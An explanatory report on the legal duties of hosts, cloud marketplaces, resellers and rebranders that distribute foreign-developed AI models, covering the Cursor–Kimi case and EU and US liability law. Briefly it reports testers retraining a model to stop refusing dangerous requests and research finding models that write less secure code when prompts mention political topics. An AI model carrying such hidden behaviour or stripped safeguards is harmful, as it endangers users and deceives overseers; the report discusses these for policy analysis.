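# Responsibilities of resellers and cloud marketplaces that distribute foreign-developed AI models

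## Who stands between a foreign developer and a user

An AI model often reaches its users through intermediaries, which are companies other than the developer that trained it. Some intermediaries run the model on their own computers, some list it in a catalogue or sell access to it, and some build it into a product under a new name. They matter most when the developer is in another country, because a customer, court or regulator at home may be unable to reach anyone else. Their responsibilities for testing a model, guarding its use, dealing with incidents and paying for harm are still largely unsettled. Laws on defective products, online platforms and AI each cover some of these responsibilities, and private contracts cover much of the rest.

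More than one company can stand between a foreign developer and a user, as the code editor Cursor shows. In January 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published a model called Kimi K2.5. On 19 March Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes Cursor, released a coding model named Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. Within hours an outside developer found a label in Cursor's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, according to an April letter to Anysphere from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a public post, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), and said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

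When a programmer asks Composer 2 a question, the question goes first to servers that Anysphere rents from Amazon. Anysphere forwards it to a company that runs the model, and the answer comes back the same way. On Cursor's *安全* ("Security") page, Anysphere names three such companies for its custom models: Fireworks, Baseten and Together. Fireworks handles requests in the United States, Canada, Europe, Tokyo and the United Arab Emirates. Anysphere also states there that it has no infrastructure in China and that, as far as it knows, no Chinese company handles its data. If so, Moonshot, whose training helped shape the answer, does not receive the question.

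### The kinds of intermediary

A company's role is better judged by what it does with the model than by what it calls itself. Fireworks is a host, which means it runs the model on its own computers and uses it to answer users' requests. A cloud marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, is a cloud provider's catalogue of models made by other companies. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes AI as a stack of four layers, from top to bottom: applications, models, cloud data centres and chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, so their catalogues are an obvious place for a foreign developer to look for business customers.

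A reseller sells access to a model that the developer or another company runs. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, is close to a pure reseller. Soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, OpenRouter was offering it from seven hosts (Willison 2026). An app store is further removed from the model. It distributes an app that connects to a model over the internet, and the model usually stays on the developer's servers.

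A model repository stores models for other people to download. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, identify uploading by outsiders as the key feature of these platforms, of which Hugging Face is the best known. The last type of intermediary is a firm that adapts or rebrands a model, as Anysphere did. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, describe training Kimi K2.5 further in two rounds, first on a large body of code and then by rewarding the model for completing programming tasks. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Other firms adapt a model far less and change little besides its name.

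The same company can have several of these roles. Hugging Face stores models for download and also rents out computers to run them, so it is both a repository and a host. EU law uses categories that don't match these roles, such as importer, distributor and provider, each with its own legal test.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a request. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer or a licensed host. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes these from fully open-source models, whose developers also release the code and training data. A host of an open-weight model therefore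 has the weights but no record of how the developer made the model.

A company that hosts a foreign model may have no contract with its developer. A host needs a deal to offer a closed model, because the developer has to hand over the weights or connect its own servers. Open weights come with a public licence that sets terms for anyone who downloads the files, and nobody signs anything. The developer may never learn the host's name, and nobody is obliged to answer the host's questions or warn it of a defect. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and property hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb told congressional investigators it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had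 paid none of them. The delivery company DoorDash gave the same answer.

Chinese developers have a commercial reason to give their models away. American export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy, and an analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that publishing the weights lets such a company use other people's computers. Outside hosts serve the users whom the developer could not serve itself.

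The terms are tightening, though. The Kimi K3 licence requires a business that offers models as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A company with enough computers can still download K3 for its own use without contacting Moonshot. So large hosts of the newest Chinese models will probably have a contract with the developer, but many businesses that run the weights themselves will not.

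### What each intermediary can see and do

A company can only be responsible for what it can notice or change. The usual position is as follows, though a contract can widen or narrow any part of it.

| | Host | Cloud marketplace | Reseller | App store | Model repository | Firm that adapts or rebrands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees prompts | Yes | Where it runs the model | Where requests pass through it | No | Not after a download | Yes |
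| Knows the customer | Direct customer only | Account holder | Buyer | Account holder | Often nobody | Its own users |
| Sees training data | No | No | No | No | Only what the uploader publishes | Only what it added |
| Can test | Yes | Yes | From outside, by sending prompts | The app only | Yes, on the files it stores | Yes |
| Can filter and log | Yes | Where it runs the model | Where requests pass through it | No | Not after a download | Yes |
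| Can switch off | Its own service | Its listing and its own service | Its own sales | New downloads of the app | New downloads of the model | Its own product |
| Can recall | Only the version it serves | Only a version it serves | No | Seldom | No | Only the version it serves |
| Can notify | Direct customers | Account holders | Buyers | Account holders, in principle | By a notice on the model's page | Its own users |

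Large hosts and marketplaces already have most of these tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways of controlling a model while people use it, drawing on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, including identifying the account behind a request, filtering outputs, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, suspending a customer, and retiring a model version with notice. A large cloud company can therefore hardly claim that it lacks the means. But this assessment assumes that the operator wants the controls to work, and platforms cannot monitor someone running open weights on a private machine.

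A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the refusal rate of a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A filter that a host runs separately from the model survives this tampering, as Ansari points out, and so do account limits and suspension. For open-weight models, the host's own safeguards therefore matter more than the developer's.

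Marketplaces sometimes add such a layer even when a closed model's developer has its own filters. Google runs its own detector for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's models on Vertex AI, and for some of the most capable models it keeps prompts and answers for 60 days. By contrast, Fireworks, Baseten and Together have agreed to retain no data from Cursor customers who turn on its privacy mode, which protects the customers' code but leaves the hosts with little to search after an incident.

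No intermediary can recall a model once other people have downloaded it. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy covering such a case. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive proposed keeping the model available with more warnings but removing the online demonstration and one-click launch. Staff eventually blocked access altogether, as Gorwa and Veale recount. This stopped new downloads but did not remove the copies people already had.

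### Four duties

Dividing responsibility along the chain means assigning four jobs. Testing before release means finding out what a model does and what it does badly. Safeguards and monitoring are the filters, account checks and logs that operate while people use the model. Incident response means noticing that something has gone wrong, stopping the harm, looking for the cause, and warning customers and authorities. Compensation means paying people for their losses, because a court orders it or because a contract contains an indemnity, which is a promise to pay another party's losses from certain claims.

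These jobs do not naturally fall to one company. In the Cursor chain, for example, the Cursor Research Team chose Kimi K2.5 by testing its coding knowledge, how well it predicted the company's own code, how well it kept track of a program's state, and how efficiently it ran. These tests measure how well a model does the job, and an unsafe model can pass them. The House committees therefore asked Anysphere for every security audit and search for hidden backdoors that anyone had done on its Chinese models, or an explanation if there were none.

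Responsibility for responding to incidents is divided differently. Anysphere knows its users and promises to email all of them about a major security incident. Fireworks can stop serving the model, but its customer is Anysphere, and it doesn't know Anysphere's users. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.5, its warning would have to pass through both companies to reach a programmer. Airbnb has no arrangement with Alibaba, so it would have to watch for public announcements.

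### Knowledge on one side, legal reach on the other

Each of these jobs is harder to assign when the developer is foreign. The developer holds the training data, training records and its own test results, and it may have no office, property or representative in the user's country. A court there may still give judgment against it, but collecting the money can be difficult, and a regulator's order has little force against a company with nothing to lose locally. The intermediary has a local address, a bank account and customers it could lose, but it may know very little about how the developer made the model.

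An intermediary can fill in only part of the missing knowledge by testing the model. Some Chinese models produced less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to independent research that the House committees cited and Bot Mutiny summarised. An ordinary coding test would miss this because it would never mention those topics. A company that holds the weights can probe the model at length, retrain it and keep a fixed copy for investigators. A reseller of a closed model can only send it prompts, but it may have a contract with someone who knows the answers. An open-weight host often has nobody to ask, despite its full access to the model.

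Prompts, complaints and signs of misuse reach the host and the firm whose name is on the product. A developer whose weights run on machines it does not control learns of a failure only if somebody reports it.

Legal jurisdiction over an AI service rarely involves only one country. Ansari notes that a user may send a request from one country to a company headquartered in a second, which answers it in a data centre in a third, on chips from a manufacturer in a fourth. Much of the world trains no leading models and can govern only how companies deploy them, so its regulators must act mainly through intermediaries. This concern applies to American developers as well as Chinese ones, since OpenAI is a foreign developer to a customer in Seoul or Tokyo.

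Sometimes the user does not know that a foreign developer is involved. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) warned that companies can download a model once, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Customers of Cursor's Composer 2 learned of Moonshot's role because a stranger read the network traffic. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger later called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

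## Product liability when the maker is abroad

Product liability law requires the maker of a defective product to compensate people the product injures. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The right to compensation is of little use if the maker has no office or property within reach of the local courts. For cars, power tools and toys, lawmakers usually solved this problem by making the local importer or seller liable too.

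In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that a car dealer could be strictly liable for faulty brakes, and gave the standard reasons for holding sellers liable. The dealer may be the only business in the chain that the injured person can practically sue. It can also press the manufacturer for safer products, and the two can settle afterwards who bears the cost. A 1985 European Community directive similarly made importers liable as if they had made the product. In both systems, the importer or seller can try to recover the money from the maker. If the maker has vanished or refuses to pay, the loss stays with a business that chose its supplier and could have bought insurance.

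This reasoning applies only partly to AI models. A toy importer has a supplier, an invoice and some bargaining power. Airbnb has no agreement with Alibaba, so it has no supplier to press for a safer version of Qwen and no contract to claim under. American courts have jurisdiction over Airbnb, but it would struggle to pass the cost of a claim back to Alibaba.

### What the European Directive covers

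The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The first published text read "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither set of rules, because the old rules cover only products launched before that date. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A model already on the market stays under the old rules until somebody modifies it substantially. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update may also bring a model under the new rules, but the Directive's wording supports this only if the update is a substantial modification.

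The 1985 definition of a product was brief and left room for argument over whether it covered software, according to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*. The new definition explicitly covers software. Under the directive's recitals, its explanatory opening paragraphs, this includes AI systems, whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service.

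Under the Directive, neither information nor "the mere source code of software" is a product. Model weights are hard to classify because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. A court could avoid the problem by treating the weights as a component, which the Directive defines as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected to it. The finished application is clearly software, and therefore a product.

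Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation. They can claim for death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work. A hobbyist whose family photographs were deleted by a coding assistant could therefore claim the cost of restoring them. A company could not claim for the loss of its database. Lost profits, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. Most direct customers of a cloud marketplace are businesses, so they must rely on their contracts or other laws to recover their own losses.

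Contracts cannot limit the right to compensation of those the Directive protects, and national law may not cap the amount. The €500 that claimants in Austria had to bear themselves for property damage also disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### Who is liable, and in what order

Article 8 of the Directive lists the possible defendants. The right-hand column below applies each category to AI. In several rows, this application is an interpretation that no court has tested.

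| Defendant | When liable | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whenever its product is defective and causes covered harm | The firm whose name is on the application |
| Manufacturer of a component | When its part made the whole product defective | The developer of the underlying model |
| Importer, and authorised representative | When the manufacturer is outside the EU | A European host that first offers a foreign model |
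| Fulfilment service provider | When the EU has neither of those two | A warehouse that packs and posts goods |
| Distributor | When nobody above can be found in the EU and it fails to name one within a month | A reseller |
| Online platform for consumers | As for a distributor, if it also appeared to be the seller | Some app stores |

An injured person can sue a foreign manufacturer and its importer together and collect the full damages from either, so the first three rows are not an order in which claims must be brought.

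A distributor can avoid liability more easily. When the injured person asks it to identify a liable company in the EU or its own supplier, it is not liable if it does so within a month. A reseller that bought access from a host in Paris would name the host. A reseller that bought access directly from a developer in Shenzhen and was the first to offer the model in the EU could not avoid liability this way, because it would be the importer.

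The platform rule is narrower still. It applies only to platforms where consumers buy from traders, and only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, was the supplier. An app store that clearly displays the developer's name is probably not liable under this rule, and the rule does not cover a catalogue that sells only to businesses.

Two rules matter most for AI, because each makes an intermediary liable as a manufacturer. The first applies to any company that presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on a product. Anysphere sells Composer 2 under its own name, so it would be treated as the manufacturer in an injured European user's claim, whatever share of the training Moonshot did. Nobody would need to establish who had imported Kimi K2.5.

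The second covers a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would probably qualify, but training it to use a hotel's tone of voice probably would not.

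A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a refurbished washing machine with a new door and an old motor, but it is harder to use for a neural network, because further training can change weights throughout the model and make an unaffected part hard to identify. Some training methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which would give the modifier a better argument.

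It is also unclear whether a developer controls the changes that others make to its open-weight model. Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a modification that it "authorises or consents to", and an open-weight licence usually lets anyone modify the model. If such a licence counts as consent, a developer in Beijing would be responsible for retraining by strangers. Under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to others connecting components to its product merely by making this technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But a written permission goes further than a failure to prohibit. A court would probably hesitate to hold a developer responsible for changes it could neither see nor stop, though the text does not settle the question.

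### Proving a defect in somebody else's model

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the product is a neural network. The Directive therefore lets a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from what it holds. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

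When the developer is abroad, much of the best evidence is too, but the disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A cloud company can hand over its logs, filter settings and test results but not Alibaba's training records, and it will not face a presumption for failing to produce those records. A later rule fills much of this gap. If the case is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

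The defendant can rebut each presumption, but a local company is at a disadvantage because it must respond to evidence of a likely defect without knowing how the developer trained the model. It also cannot escape liability by showing that it had no means of discovering the defect itself. The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the importer knew. Keeping no prompts or answers reduces what a host has to disclose, but also leaves it with less evidence for its defence.

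Business groups object that the presumptions in the EU's new Product Liability Directive come close to reversing the burden of proof. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that business leaders and lawyers at a Brussels roundtable in March 2026 warned that national differences could increase litigation, and that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The concern about national differences has some basis, since Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the claimant's difficulties in less demanding terms than the Directive does. Without the presumptions, however, an injured user would have to obtain training records from a foreign company that has no reason to cooperate.

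### Free models and the open-source exclusion

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Many Chinese models are free to download, so their developers may try to rely on this exemption. It is uncertain whether the models qualify as free and open-source software and whether their development or supply counts as non-commercial, and the exemption requires both.

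The software must first be free and open-source. The European Union describes this as software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely use, modify and redistribute. A developer that publishes weights but keeps its training code and data private has shared only part of what it used. A licence that restricts commercial hosting, as Kimi K3's does, is hard to call free in this sense.

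The supply must also be non-commercial, but the Directive treats even a free product as being on the market if a company supplies it in the course of business. A university group that uploads a small model is probably outside the rules. Alibaba sells cloud computing and Moonshot sells access to its models, so an injured person could argue that the companies release free weights to advertise their paid services. The developers would reply that placing open-source software in a public repository does not ordinarily count as supplying it to the market. The injured person seems to have the better argument, at least against companies that charge for the same model elsewhere.

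If the exclusion does apply, it protects only the developer. A manufacturer that builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product is still liable for that software's defects. The manufacturer is also less likely to recover its losses from the developer, because the Directive preserves claims between companies that are liable for the same damage, and an excluded developer is not liable.

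### Whether anyone imports a model served over a network

The European Union defines an importer as anyone who "places a product from a third country on the Union market". Placing a product means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. The definition does not mention borders, shipping or customs. Software counts as a product even when people use it through the cloud, so a European host that is the first to offer a Chinese model there under the developer's name is probably its importer.

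The word "first" could be hard to apply to AI models, though. EU product law normally applies to each individual item, so two shops that each bring a crate of the same toy into the EU are both importers. Every host of an open-weight model makes its own copy. If each copy counts as a separate product, all the hosts are importers. If all the copies count as one product, the first host to offer the model is the importer, and the others are distributors, who can avoid liability by naming the importer. For a model with several hosts, such as Kimi K3, this would affect who pays damages.

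Suppose instead that a European uses the developer's own website, which runs on servers in China. The developer supplies the product directly, so there is no separate importer. The user may still be able to claim against an authorised representative in the EU, because the AI Act requires some foreign developers to appoint one and the Directive makes that representative liable for damage. If there is no representative, the only other party that could be liable under Article 8 is the fulfilment service provider.

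A cloud company fits the definition of a fulfilment service provider poorly. The term covers a business that offers at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) without owning the product. These words describe the handling of parcels, and the definition excludes postal and freight services, an exclusion that would make little sense in a rule about computing. VerkehrsRundschau's *Produkthaftungsrecht-Reform* discusses the rule as a risk for freight forwarders, the businesses it most clearly fits. One could still argue by analogy that a cloud stores a model, packages it in a software container and dispatches its answers to the right address. The European Union's reason for including fulfilment service providers supports the analogy, because they help products from outside the Union reach its market and do much of an importer's work.

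Cloud companies face a greater risk from the Directive's definition of a "related service", a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The Directive treats such a service as a component of the product. An application that sends every question to a hosted model cannot work without the host. If the application's maker controls that connection, the host may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The rules do not cover services as such, so a company that only rents out computing power has a better defence than one that chooses, runs and updates the model.

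According to EUbusiness, the Directive aims to ensure that an injured person can always claim against some company in the Union. It comes close for boxed goods, but a foreign developer that serves Europeans directly and has no representative can still leave them with nobody to sue in the Union. The drafters foresaw that some victims would have no liable party, since Article 8 allows member states to compensate them from special funds, but it does not require states to create any.

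### National law on 9 December

EU directives bind governments, which must turn them into national law. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive when suing a private company, so it matters when each country acts. By about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

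Germany's Bundestag has since scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the bill that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria will miss that date. Its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. An Austrian injured by a new AI product in mid-December would have to start from the old national law, under which the status of software is less certain, and ask the court to interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

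Countries may not make the rules stricter or milder unless the Directive permits it, but Denmark proposes to keep its own rule on distributors. Under that rule, once the injured person has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, the distributor must show that it did not make the product dangerous. Denmark argues that this is liability for fault, which the Directive leaves to national law. If the argument succeeds, a Danish reseller could still face a claim even if it named its supplier within the month allowed.

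### American sellers and absent makers

The United States has no general federal law of product liability, so the rules vary by state. The traditional rule, which spread in the 1960s, makes every commercial seller in the distribution chain strictly liable for defects. Shops and wholesalers complained that they were paying for defects they could not have discovered in sealed boxes. Many states responded with innocent-seller statutes, which protect a seller that did not make the product and did nothing wrong.

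Texas passed its version, section 82.003 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code, in 2003. A seller that did not manufacture the product is not liable unless one of several exceptions applies. Some concern the seller's own conduct, such as helping to design the product, altering it, or knowing of the defect when supplying it. Another applies when the manufacturer is insolvent or "not subject to the jurisdiction of the court", so an importer can still be liable in those cases, as it could before the statute. If the claimant serves a foreign manufacturer through the Texas secretary of state and gets no response, the court must presume that it has no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, unless the seller can bring the manufacturer into the case.

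Foreign makers are absent from product liability suits more often than one might expect. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a metal-shearing machine made by an English company. The company sold its machines across the United States through an independent distributor in Ohio, which had since gone bankrupt, and at most four of them had reached New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that the New Jersey courts had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. Four justices thought the manufacturer had never aimed its business at New Jersey. Two others agreed on the result because a single sale there was not enough under earlier cases. The three dissenters thought it absurd that a manufacturer could seek customers throughout the United States and avoid the courts of the state where its machine injured someone.

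Justice Breyer, who wrote for the two justices in the middle, asked what the rule would mean for a company that sells worldwide from its website or through an intermediary such as Amazon, but he did not answer. *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) made suits somewhat easier for claimants by holding that a company that systematically serves a state's market for a product can face a suit there over an injury from that product, even if it sold the particular item elsewhere. A Chinese developer with thousands of paying subscribers in Texas is therefore a plausible defendant there, while one that only posted weights on a global repository has a much better argument that it never targeted Texas.

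### Two Amazon cases

The closest American precedents for cloud marketplaces involve physical goods sold through Amazon's marketplace, and they conflict. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a Californian bought a replacement laptop battery from a Hong Kong company that traded on Amazon under another name. The battery exploded months later and burned her badly. The Hong Kong company never appeared in court. Amazon had listed the battery, taken the payment, stored the battery in its warehouse and shipped it in an Amazon package. The California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be strictly liable because, whatever its role was called, it was "pivotal in bringing the product here to the consumer".

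In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a Texas family bought a remote control on Amazon from a seller that used a Chinese name and that nobody could find afterwards. Their small daughter swallowed its battery and was permanently injured. The Supreme Court of Texas held that Amazon was not a "seller" under the state's product liability law, because when a product is sold, only a company that gives up title (legal ownership) is a seller. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote control but never owned it. The exception for absent manufacturers did not help the family, since it can only restore the liability of a seller.

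The Californian court considered what Amazon did in the sale, while the Texan court considered whether Amazon owned the product. The Californian approach extends fairly easily to a cloud marketplace for AI models, because the marketplace lists the model, bills the customer, runs the model on its own machines and can withdraw it. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), a second California appeal court held that Amazon could be liable even for a hoverboard that had never passed through its warehouse. That ruling would help a claimant against a marketplace that only lists a model and takes payment.

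The Texas approach hardly fits software. A customer who uses a model online buys temporary access, and nobody in the chain transfers ownership. A strict reading of *McMillan* could therefore mean that online AI has no seller. A Texas court might equally decide that the title test applies only to sales, and look for another test when a company licenses a product. Both rulings also assume a physical product. The main question in the next case was whether an AI application is a product at all.

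### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software and so could not be a product. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

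Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect arose from its design, but not where it arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. A missing age check is a matter of design, while a false or cruel sentence looks more like expression, even though the company's training choices made it possible. Most injuries from language models will involve both design and expression.

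The claim against Google matters most for intermediaries. Google had not released Character.AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the app's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, which later licensed it back, hired key engineers and provided cloud services. Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. The court accepted that her allegations could meet the second test and counted the access to Google's cloud infrastructure among the facts in her favour, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

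Google answered that it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", as Futurism reported. In January 2026, before a jury had decided the dispute, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

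*Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may follow or ignore. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats it as a sign that existing law can deal with harm from AI without new doctrines. The case is weak support for that conclusion because it never reached evidence about Google's actual role. It is also a poor guide to an ordinary host's liability, because Google's alleged involvement went far beyond renting out computers. The ruling would pose a greater risk to a cloud company whose engineers help a customer build a foreign model into an app than to one that only supplies the computers.

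Courts elsewhere have not settled whether software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes courts as still undecided on whether product liability covers such features.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It distinguishes developers from deployers and defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for itself or for others, which is broad enough to include a host. The bill also covers financial and reputational harm, which goes well beyond the European Directive.

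A deployer would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the court has no jurisdiction over the developer, or the developer is bankrupt or otherwise out of reach, the deployer may owe whatever the developer would have owed. It can then seek repayment from the developer, including legal fees. This rule applies the Texas exception for absent manufacturers to AI, without the difficulty over title that arises in Texas.

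According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, Title IV of the bill would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers before making an AI system available there. The agent would have to be permanent, and the developer would appear in a public registry, according to BillTrack50's summary. Claimants would then avoid the slow process of serving papers through the Chinese authorities. The right to sue under federal law may help them even more, because a court hearing a federal claim can sometimes consider a foreign company's dealings with the whole country when no single state has jurisdiction. The English manufacturer in *Nicastro* would have found it far harder to avoid jurisdiction under that test.

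The two parts of the bill do not fit together perfectly. A court would have to release a deployer that had done nothing wrong once the developer was a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. A rich Chinese developer with a US agent might meet all three conditions while keeping its money in China, where collecting an American judgment depends on a Chinese court's willingness to enforce it. The injured person would then have lost the only defendant who could be made to pay. Requiring the developer to hold assets or insurance in the United States would solve this more directly than requiring a registered agent. Barring an unregistered developer from the market also does nothing about copies of open-weight models that American companies have already downloaded.

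In June 2026 the bill had five sponsors and was still in the Judiciary Committee. A longer AI bill on Senator Blackburn's website, which is also not law, repeats the first bill's headings almost word for word, including the one on foreign developers, so the idea has some support beyond its first authors.

### One injury in Germany, Texas and California

Suppose a developer in Shanghai publishes an open-weight model under a licence that permits commercial use. An American cloud company downloads it, trains it further and launches it as a household assistant under its own brand in January 2027. Its Irish subsidiary sells the subscriptions in Europe. A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the assistant whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore back. It tells her the combination is safe. She takes both and spends two weeks in hospital with internal bleeding.

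If she lives in Germany, she has a defendant she can easily sue. The cloud company put its brand on the assistant, so it is legally the manufacturer and is liable for defects anywhere in the product, including the Shanghai model. If the brand belongs to the American parent, the Irish subsidiary is probably the importer. She can sue the subsidiary in a German court, and the judgment is enforceable in Ireland.

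She may have difficulty showing that the harm came from a product rather than from information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a reader who had a skin reaction after following advice in an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The cloud company will cite that case, along with the recital that excludes information. She can reply that nobody wrote the advice beforehand, and that the software produced it in response to her question because of how the companies had trained and tested it. The Directive's recitals classify AI systems as software and state that software can cause damage when it runs. Her argument therefore seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

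She would next ask for evidence. The company must disclose its record of her conversation, its retraining data and any tests it ran on questions about medicines. If this doesn't explain the answer, she can argue that the case is too complex to prove fully and that a defect is likely. The company cannot escape liability by showing that the error was already in the Shanghai weights. She can recover her hospital costs and lost earnings, and damages for pain as far as German law allows.

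If she lives in Texas, the cloud company is again the obvious defendant, this time because it probably counts as a manufacturer. The Texas statute defines manufacturers to include anyone who designs, produces or assembles a product, and the company retrained the model and built an assistant around it. Putting its name on the product would not be enough by itself. If the company is a manufacturer, the protection for innocent sellers does not apply. She must still persuade the court that an online assistant is a product. For a design defect, Texas law also requires her to prove that a safer alternative design existed. She might point to a filter that sends questions about drug interactions to a checked medical database.

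The advice problem also arises in American law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A British publisher had produced the book, and the American defendant had only bought and distributed copies. A federal appeals court in California refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. The injured woman would try to present her claim as one about design under *Garcia*, by challenging the missing filter and the way the company tested the assistant.

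In California she would face the same argument about advice, but she would have less trouble showing that the cloud company counts as a seller. The reasoning in *Bolger* would support a claim against the company even if it had changed nothing.

The choice of defendant changes with the arrangement, as these variations on her case show.

| Change in the facts | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
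| The cloud company lists the model under the developer's name, and a small local firm builds and brands the assistant | The small firm as manufacturer, and the cloud company possibly as importer of the model or provider of a component | The small firm, and the cloud company on the reasoning in *Bolger*; doubtful in Texas, where nobody passed title |
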